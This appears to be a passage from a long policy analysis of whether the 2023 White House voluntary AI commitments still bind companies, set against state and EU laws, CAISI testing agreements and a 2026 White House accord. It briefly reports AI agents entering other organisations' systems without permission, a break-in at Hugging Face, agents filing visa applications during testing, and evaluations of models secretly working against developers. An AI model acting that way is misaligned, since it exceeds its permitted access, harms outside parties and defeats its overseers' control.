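| 2. Sharing information | Art. 55(1)(c): report serious incidents to regulators (August 2025) | SB 53 § 22757.13(c): report critical incidents to the state (January 2026); New York § 1422 (January 2027); Illinois incident reports (by January 2028) | Partly covered |
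| 3. Guarding model weights | Art. 55(1)(d): cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure (August 2025) | SB 53 § 22757.12(a)(7): practices for securing unreleased weights (January 2026); New York § 1421 (January 2027); Illinois framework (January 2028) | Covered |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | None | None | Uncovered |
| 5. Marking AI-generated sound and images | Art. 50(2): machine-readable marks (August 2026) | SB 942 §§ 22757.2 and 22757.3: free detection tool and embedded disclosures (August 2026) | Covered |
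| 6. Public reports on models | Art. 53(1)(a), (b): documents for regulators and for firms that build on the model (August 2025) | SB 53 § 22757.12(c): transparency report with each new model (January 2026); New York § 1421 (January 2027); Illinois transparency reports (by January 2028) | Partly covered |
| 7. Research on risks to society | None | None | Uncovered |
| 8. AI for society's great problems | None | None | Uncovered |

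The later laws match the White House commitments most closely on model weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering "by internal or external parties", which includes the disloyal insiders covered by the third commitment. Illinois will also require frameworks to address this subject, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

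In 2023 the companies promised to limit access to employees who need it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. SB 53 covers the same subject but lets the developer choose its measures, and the developer must then follow what it has published. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company could therefore satisfy the law by following a modest framework and still fall short of its 2023 promise.

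The laws on marking AI-generated content go further than the pledge in some respects. The EU duty covers text, which the pledge left out. SB 942 requires the marks to name the provider and the system, much as the pledge asked for an identifier of the service or model, but it has no equivalent to the pledge's commitment to work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

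The American statutes omit the social content of the three partly covered commitments. A Californian transparency report must state a model's intended uses and summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. It need not discuss fairness or bias, which the sixth commitment names, or the model's significant weaknesses in performance. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but not to tell competitors about new dangers or attempts to get round safeguards.

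Members of the public can also report critical incidents to that office, and employees who report dangers have legal protection. Neither provision requires anyone to pay outsiders for finding flaws, as a bounty program would. SB 53 assigns a state consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public, but does not require companies to contribute to it.

These results hold only for companies that the laws cover. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its framework duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same template. SB 942 applies to providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Several of the sixteen signatories mainly sell software or supply training data, and a company that has never trained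 a model above the SB 53 threshold has no duty under that law to protect its weights. For such a company, the third commitment is as uncovered as the fourth, although Anthropic or Google could say with some justification that a law has replaced the third.

### Whether foreign and state laws count

"Regulations" could be read to mean federal ones, since the White House brokered the pledges. The preface to the July 2023 text supports this reading. In it, officials promised to "take executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation" at home, and separately to work with allies on an international code of conduct. That September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as steps to take "now" while the administration worked on regulation. Morrison Foerster also assumed federal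 action when it explained the clause to clients, and called its timing "an open question".

If only federal law counts, the clause's condition has not been met. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress still had no comprehensive AI law in early December 2026. The closest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers above the same 10^26 threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even if Congress passed the bill, it would not cover several of the eight commitments.

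One argument for counting state law is that the wording does not include the word "federal", which the companies had lawyers and could have added. State laws also protect the same people as the pledges did, at least in part, and a developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three state laws have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes a related argument that Governor Gavin Newsom made when he signed the bill, that California could shape policy elsewhere "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". His remark can support either side, since he presents state law as filling a federal gap but also concedes that the gap exists.

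The case that European law has ended the commitments is weaker. European law protects people in the EU, and a company can delay a product there or give European users safeguards that Americans do not get. An American who relied on the 2023 pledges has no European regulator to complain to. Legislators can choose to accept foreign rules as a substitute. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would treat a developer as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. But the sponsor had to write that in expressly, and the duration clause contains nothing comparable.

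Excluding EU law doesn't change any of the "covered" results for the largest developers, because California law alone covers both. Excluding state law as well removes all of them.

State laws may also not last as long as the pledges. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in its three fields, though Trahan proposed in November 2026 to let stronger state laws stand. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if a company dropped a pledge because of SB 53, the public might later have neither the pledge nor the law.

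### One by one or all together

The clause refers to "these voluntary commitments" and the "issues" as groups. The natural grammatical reading is that all eight commitments last until regulations cover substantially all of their subjects. Laws cover two of the eight and parts of three others, so on this reading all eight are still in force, including those on weights and content marking, which now have counterparts in law.

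If every commitment needs a matching law, the other seven could last forever, because no legislature is likely to order companies to work on climate change or cancer, as the eighth commitment has them do. The companies are unlikely to have meant this, since they described the arrangement as temporary. The word "substantially" lets the commitments end even if no law covers some minor subject, but three whole commitments and the social parts of three more are not minor.

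The alternative is to end each commitment when a law covers its subject. This gives sensible results in the easy cases. A large developer could say that SB 942 has superseded its promise to mark images, but it would still be bound to offer rewards for finding flaws. The method is harder to apply when a law covers only part of a commitment. SB 53 deals with red-teaming for catastrophic risks, so the rest of the first commitment, red-teaming for bias and discrimination, would have to remain as a separate promise, though nobody drafted it as one.

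A company could also claim that all the commitments ended once laws covered the most important ones. This reading favors companies over the public, and the text gives little indication of which commitments are the most important. The preface treats safety, security and trust as three equal principles behind the list, and the social commitments fall under trust.

Reading the commitments one by one is the fairest of these approaches, because each commitment then ends when a law duplicates it, and a law on model weights does not end a promise about bug bounties. The grammar, however, favours reading them as a set. On either reading, the fourth, seventh and eighth commitments are still in force for every signatory that has not withdrawn them.

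SB 53 does not settle whether the White House commitments still apply. Its duties are "cumulative" with duties under other law, so a developer cannot use it to escape another statute, but the provision does not mention voluntary promises. The legislature acknowledged that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good practice, but it found the resulting reports too uneven, so it made reporting compulsory. It was criticizing voluntary promises as a system, and it did not release any company from them.

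### Whether Biden's order had already ended them

A signatory might argue that the clause took effect long before any state acted. Section 4.2 of Biden's AI order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry. The same White House that had brokered the pledges thus imposed compulsory federal duties on three of their subjects.

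The argument has several weaknesses. A duty to report test results is not a duty to run tests, so even on those three subjects the order required less than the pledges did. It placed no comparable duties on companies for bounties or research into bias. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports under the order in September 2024 but had not made it final when Trump revoked the order.

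The White House did not act as if the pledges had ended, either. It accepted Apple as a new signatory after Biden had signed the order. The White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (May 2024) listed both "the President's AI executive order" and the companies' voluntary commitments as foundations for further work. Scale AI's later assurance to FedScoop would also make little sense if the company thought its commitments had expired a year earlier.

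Even if the argument succeeds and the pledges ended at some point under Biden, Trump's revocation of the order would not obviously bring them back. "Until" sets a single end point for the intention, and the clause doesn't address what happens if the regulations later disappear. Under Congress's rule for its own statutes, repealing an act that had repealed an earlier one does not revive the earlier one unless Congress expressly provides for it. The rule doesn't apply to company promises, but the reasoning carries over, because a company that had been free of a commitment for a year would take it on again only by choosing to.

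One argument that the pledges still apply is that the companies offered them to cover the time before binding rules, and after January 2025 there were again no such federal rules. A member of the public could reasonably have expected the pledges to cover that period too. But this is a stronger reason to ask the companies to renew their pledges than to conclude that the pledges renewed automatically. Anthropic in effect renewed its own through Jack Clark's reply of March 2025, which gave the public a new statement to rely on, however the order had affected the old one.

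### The pledge and the law on sexual images

Biden's White House brokered another set of pledges, on image-based sexual abuse, a subject Congress took up soon afterwards under the next president. The term means creating or spreading sexual images of people without their consent, or creating or spreading sexual images of children. The White House wanted both pledges and a law from the beginning. Its May 2024 call to action asked technology companies to help fight this abuse and asked Congress to strengthen legal protection.

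The pledges came first. The White House (2024) announced on 12 September 2024 that AI developers and one supplier of data had made three commitments:

- Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI would source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse.
- The same companies, without Common Crawl, would stress-test their models repeatedly during development so that the models do not produce such images.
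- Those five would also remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

The announcement describes these commitments as building on those from 2023 but includes no clause on how long the new ones last, so it does not provide for a later law to end them.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent in specified circumstances. It also covers "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Websites and apps that mainly host material from their users must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. They had a year to prepare before enforcement of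 the removal duty began on 19 May 2026, with possible civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act Enforcement Starts Now* (2026).

The pledges and the Act address the same abuse at different stages. The pledges cover a model's training data and outputs, while the Act covers what people publish and how fast platforms take it down. The Act does not require developers to clean training data or test models. An AI developer that runs no forum for user content does not qualify as a "covered platform" on that ground, so it could comply with the Act while ignoring all three pledges.

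Other companies' promises in the same announcement are closer to what the law requires. Snap committed to strengthening the ways its users report abuse, and Microsoft was testing a system to find duplicates of reported images and remove them from Bing's search results. One can argue that the law has superseded promises like these, at least where a platform falls under the Act. That argument extends to the dataset and testing pledges only if "the same issue" means nothing more specific than sexual images and AI. If the 2023 clause had applied here, the broad reading of "issues" would have ended a promise about training data because Congress had passed a law about removing posts.

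The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* still named the pledge, after the change of president and two months after the FTC began enforcing the new law. The company says that it filters some of its datasets for sexual images of children and is introducing similar technology to detect non-consensual images of adults. It also says that its Claude models do not generate images or video of people, so the promise about outputs requires little of it.

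### Anthropic's two safety documents

Anthropic also has a voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which is older than its Frontier Compliance Framework. The company says this policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

The two documents cover different sets of risks. The compliance framework assesses cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, including AI research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, and the compliance framework's list omits automated research. Anthropic evidently does not think a law on catastrophic risk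 replaces a voluntary policy on the same subject.

This is evidence of one company's attitude, and only indirect evidence about the 2023 pledges. Anthropic wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy itself and can rewrite it at any time, as it did in February 2026. A company might keep such a policy for its own reasons and still consider a promise to a former administration to have ended. But Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that SB 53 had superseded its White House commitments as a set, because the company opens the same page by describing how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments.

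On marking AI-generated content, Anthropic relies more on the law. It says it has followed technical developments in watermarking and is "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". The 2023 pledge already required little of Anthropic in this area, because Claude produces text and synthetic speech, and the pledge did not cover the default voices of AI assistants.

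## Testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Unlike the White House commitments, which had no agency backing them, these agreements were with a government agency that stayed open after Biden left office. The Trump administration changed the institute's name, mission and director, and the agreements also changed.

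### What the companies agreed to in 2024

The memoranda provided for access to models before and after release. If testers find a problem before release, the company can still fix it or delay the model. Testing after release covers the version people actually use.

NIST also announced joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest improvements to the companies. The announcement does not require a company to accept a suggestion or to hold a model back until testing is finished.

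The announcement summarises the memoranda without reproducing them, and gives no end date, notice period or grounds for either side to withdraw. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether the agreements were due to expire or whether a company could leave at any time. The agency may since have removed documentation about its testing agreements. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August 2026, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited press reports that it had, and asked the department to explain why by 1 September (Khanna 2026).

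These agreements were more exposed to Trump's January 2025 orders than the White House commitments were. The review Trump ordered covered agency actions, and a federal agency had signed the agreements. NIST had also written that the evaluations would build on Biden's order. An agency head could have made a respectable case for rescinding the agreements. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, instead kept voluntary testing and gave it a new purpose.

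### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of past "censorship and regulations" carried out "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

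The tasks listed below those remarks departed less from past practice. CAISI would stay within NIST, "establish voluntary agreements" with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He added some tasks that had little to do with the 2024 agreements, such as looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI would therefore continue to make agreements, but Lutnick did not mention Anthropic or OpenAI or say what would happen to the two existing agreements.

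Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the institute had continued to evaluate models and had published an assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although people had expected it to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration. Anthropic's July 2026 transparency page lists CAISI, UK AISI and METR among the outside organisations that have tested its models. The page gives no dates or findings for these tests, so it confirms that the relationship with CAISI continued but shows little about how much testing took place.

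### The renegotiation and the new partners

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements build on "previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

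That sentence doesn't identify the earlier partners, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* misread it as referring to earlier partnerships with the companies in the new announcement. A spokesperson clarified to Axios that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Neither NIST nor Axios named any company that had joined in 2025.

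The two NIST announcements show how the official account of the testing changed.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with updated memoranda for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Access | Major new models before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment after deployment |
| Subject | Capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | Capabilities and risks that bear on national security, and international AI competition |
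| Who takes part | The institute, with UK AISI helping on feedback | CAISI and evaluators from across government, in classified settings where needed |
| Policy it serves | Biden's AI order and the White House commitments | The secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan |
| Term and termination | Not stated | Not stated |

The access is nearly the same in both columns, but the purpose has narrowed. The "range of risk areas" in the 2024 announcement could have covered a model that gave biased medical advice, but such a model would be an unlikely subject for a national-security test. NIST also did not mention the White House commitments in 2026, although in 2024 it had presented the evaluations as building on them.

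The 2024 agreements therefore continued in an amended form. "Updated" could mean that the old documents were changed or that new ones replaced them, and outsiders cannot tell which without the texts. Either way, the spokesperson treated the partnerships as continuous. NIST did not disclose who asked for the changes. Both of its stated reasons came from the administration, which suggests that the government initiated the changes, although a company could have requested its own terms at the same time.

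NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. NIST did not break the total down by year or company, so the total doesn't show how much testing happened in the months after Trump took office.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that "all five major frontier labs" now gave the government early access. That count leaves out Meta, which signed the White House commitments in 2023 and still develops large models. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing builds trust in AI systems and helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks. Microsoft made a similar agreement with UK AISI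 at the same time.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Four weeks later Trump created a second route for government testing. He had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed an order without a ceremony, Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which was to work as follows:

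1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
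3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, who may have it for months before the public does, if the public gets it at all. News reports, including the Associated Press article *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), often described the period as a review before public release. Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for any compulsory licence or clearance.

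The order does not name CAISI. The officials in charge must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the NSA helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch errors, and recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centres. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of the voluntary approach but worried that officials could "weaponize" so much discretion against a company they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

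Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Although the order is public, the framework, including the terms on which a developer would take part, was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

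Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration was belatedly having to rebuild what it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". On the day of the signing, the White House posted on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and called such oversight overreach that would chill free speech and innovation. O'Brien quotes both statements but does not present the post as a reply to Warner.

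The post is accurate about the order, which covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities whose developers volunteer. But it does not answer Warner's point, since a government can redo something on a smaller scale. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand" with industry.

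Warner's criticism fits Trump's treatment of Biden's order better than his treatment of voluntary testing. Trump dismantled the order, including the requirement that developers report the results of their red-team tests, and the new order does not restore that requirement. His administration also removed "safety" from the institute's name and narrowed its work, but it never dismantled the voluntary testing, which the new order most resembles. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the new order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

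### Why the agreements lasted

The agreements may have survived because a working agency was party to them. CAISI employed people to test models, and early access helped them do that better, so officials there had a reason to maintain the agreements and negotiate new versions. No official had a comparable reason to check whether Adobe was still keeping its commitment to research bias.

The dates support this explanation. Lutnick made voluntary agreements one of CAISI's tasks in June 2025, while the administration was promising to free AI companies from oversight. Concern about Claude Mythos, the model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed Washington, cannot explain that decision, because Anthropic announced the model ten months later, in April 2026. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract when the spokesperson described its testing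 partnership as ongoing. A promise that depended on goodwill between the company and the White House would probably not have survived the dispute.

CAISI offered the agreements only weak protection, though. Tom's Hardware noted that it lacks permanent legal standing, and Lutnick had remade it by announcement. Officials reportedly pushed out one director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna's August letter cites reports that the White House then ousted his successor, Chris Fall, and describes CAISI as having no permanent director.

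Officials also reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials about this on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Gizmodo reported that one of them, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, was among those who had given the instruction, and that CAISI was expected to continue evaluating models internally. A company could therefore keep its agreement by handing over every major model on time, while the public learned nothing from the tests.

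Officials with that much control over CAISI could presumably have ended its agreements too, but they kept the access. This suggests that the agreements survived more because the government had a use for the access than because the agency was strong. Staff still mattered, because access to an unreleased model is of little use to a government with nobody able to test it.

The rival explanation is that the security fears of 2026 would have produced testing agreements even if none had existed. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the June order. After the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the model. An administration this worried would have wanted early access to such models even without the 2024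 agreements. It was also willing to bypass CAISI to get that access, since Trump gave the NSA the leading role in the new framework.

This explanation fits the order well, and plausibly fits the three agreements CAISI announced a month after Mythos. It doesn't explain well why the government kept voluntary testing for the fifteen months before Mythos, when there was no comparable alarm. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also told clients that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, so the new framework did not necessarily start from nothing.

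Companies may also have had other reasons to stay in the testing programme. By June 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the administration over export controls on its latest models, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, and officials were considering new conditions for companies that sell AI to the government. A developer in that position might hesitate to leave a voluntary programme. Its continued participation is therefore weaker evidence that it felt bound by its promise than it would be if the government had nothing else to offer or withhold.

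The dates on the updated memoranda would help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic and OpenAI signed them in 2025, CAISI was renewing its agreements before the alarm over Mythos began. If they signed in April or May 2026, the same fears that led to the June order may have prompted the renewal of agreements that were close to lapsing.

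## The White House accord of September 2026

The testing agreements continued because CAISI and the companies revised them, but nobody revised the White House commitments of 2023. On 29 September 2026, Trump's White House announced a new safety pledge by six AI companies, five of which had also made the 2023 commitments. If the new pledge superseded the old one, those five companies no longer have to keep the promises they made under Biden, regardless of the duration clause.

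The new pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, and on the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories, who signed alongside Trump. Four were chief executives: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman.

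The name can cause confusion because journalists had already used "accord" for the 2023 commitments. For example, The Verge reported that Adobe, Nvidia and others had joined in September 2023 under the headline *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

### The text and its four layers

The accord is one page long, with a second page for signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes nearly all of it. The text begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones, then agree to four layers of controls and audits:

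1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
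3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the same controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

If a company is testing an AI agent in a closed environment and the agent gets onto the internet, the company's monitoring software should raise an alarm. The internal team has to check whether it did and, if not, get the software repaired. The auditor makes the same check from outside, and both report to the directors. Mascellino connects the wording about hacking to real cases of this kind. Anthropic had reported four in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

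The phrase "as intended" weakens the audit, because the company decides what it intends. If it builds a crude alarm that works as designed, the auditor can report success. Business Standard reports that the accord provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly and settle standards among themselves. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS.

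The text that The Western Journal quotes does not mention the 2023 commitments, set a term or expiry date, or explain how a company may leave. The closest equivalent to the duration clause comes near the end, where the signatories write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. They add that "regardless of whether this is required of companies", each of them is committed to the controls and audits.

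In 2023 the companies stated an intention that would last until regulations arrived, whereas under the accord they are "committed" with or without a law. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, a signatory could not cite the accord's wording to argue that its promise had ended, although the promise would then add little to the law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the vague reference to future laws as leaving room for tougher federal regulation.

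### How much the two pledges overlap

| White House commitment of 2023 | Closest passage in the accord | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Monitoring of capabilities; outside assessment of controls | Partial |
| 2. Sharing information | Regular meetings of the companies on standards and best practices | Partial |
| 3. Guarding model weights | None | None |
| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | None | None |
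| 5. Marking AI-generated sound and images | None | None |
| 6. Public reports on models | None | None |
| 7. Research on risks to society | None | None |
| 8. AI for society's great problems | None | None |

Even the two partial matches are loose. An external red team attacks a model to discover what harm it could do, while the accord's auditor examines the company's own alarms and procedures, so a company could have one without the other. The 2023 commitment also covered discrimination. The accord's three example areas all concern security, although the word "like" before them leaves the list open-ended.

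The accord's only provision for sharing information is meetings between companies. In 2023 the companies had also promised to share information with governments, but the quoted text has no such promise. The passage on cybersecurity concerns what the models themselves can do or break into, not the theft of model weights.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord gives directors a role through a board committee and requires an outside auditor to check each company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues had criticised the lack of any monitoring mechanism, and the auditor and committee partly supply one. Both report to the company, so the public may learn less from the accord than from the reports on new models that the companies promised in 2023.

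### The eleven companies that did not sign

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia made both pledges. The other eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories are outside the accord: Amazon, Microsoft, Inflection, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI and Apple. xAI had joined the Seoul commitments but not the earlier White House ones.

Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting without signing, but it does not report why. Palantir might not consider itself a frontier developer, but that explanation would not fit Microsoft, which had agreed four months earlier to give CAISI early access to its models.

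The accord changes nothing for these eleven, because a new promise by Google cannot replace an old one by Adobe. Of the two White House pledges, only the 2023 text can bind the eleven, if either does.

### Whether the accord replaces the 2023 commitments

There is a case that the accord supersedes the commitments for the five companies. The White House arranged both pledges, and both concern the safety of advanced models, so a company might reasonably take the later text as what that office now expects. The administration also presented the accord as a new beginning. Basu reports that Trump compared it to "a constitution" and that his adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Sacks's remark makes little sense if the companies had accepted that responsibility in 2023 and still held it.

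These remarks show how the administration regards the accord, but they are weak evidence that the companies gave up anything, because neither man mentioned the earlier commitments. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", which suggests that he did not see it as a full list of his company's duties.

The evidence better supports the view that the accord adds to the commitments, since nothing in the quoted text cancels an earlier promise. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers as coming "in addition to any other precautions". That phrase would nearly settle the question if it came from the accord, but The Western Journal's quotations do not include it, so it may be the law firm's own wording.

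The two pledges are also compatible. Meta can set up a board committee and still mark the images its models produce. When someone makes a second, compatible promise, listeners normally expect them to keep both unless the speaker says otherwise.

The history of the 2023 commitments supports this reading. The Seoul commitments repeated them far more closely than the accord does, yet the White House still accepted Apple as a signatory to the 2023 text two months after Seoul. It evidently did not think the Seoul pledge had replaced its own. However, different governments brokered those two sets of commitments, which makes the precedent weaker.

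In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, a policy paper from around June 2026, OpenAI wrote that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments" and listed this among the building blocks of a safety framework that "already exist in the US today". The accord was still months away, so the company must have meant an earlier pledge, most probably the one from 2023. OpenAI did not promise in that passage to keep following the pledge. Still, it had avoided FedScoop's question about the commitments before Trump's inauguration, and eighteen months into his term it was citing them as part of the existing American system. If OpenAI were to claim that the narrower September accord ended those commitments, it would need to explain why.

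Replacing the whole set would also, oddly, free Google and OpenAI, which both make image generators, from the promise to mark AI-generated images while leaving Adobe and Stability AI bound by it. The accord is therefore better understood as an addition to the set. A signatory could seriously argue for replacement only on red-teaming, and even there it can comply with both texts.

### What has happened under the accord

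On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the accord, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, until the start of February 2027.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton, who said after the task force's first meeting that members had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord.

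The next day, Clayton described a policy that builds on the accord and might include mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. If the task force recommends such reporting, and Congress or an agency requires it, the government would restore by law some of the information-sharing that the accord left out.

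The first substantial step by a company came in November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators. The work varies, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
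- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training, and will publish what it finds.

Apollo's work on safeguards and METR's on monitoring are close to the audit in the accord. Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI wrote that the agreements "also support our commitments under the White House Accord", and it probably did have other reasons for making them. The company was under pressure over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and California sued it in the week ITPro published its report. OpenAI might have hired evaluators without the accord, but it publicly acknowledged its commitments.

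On 3 December the task force met the signatories and gave the accord its first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
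| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
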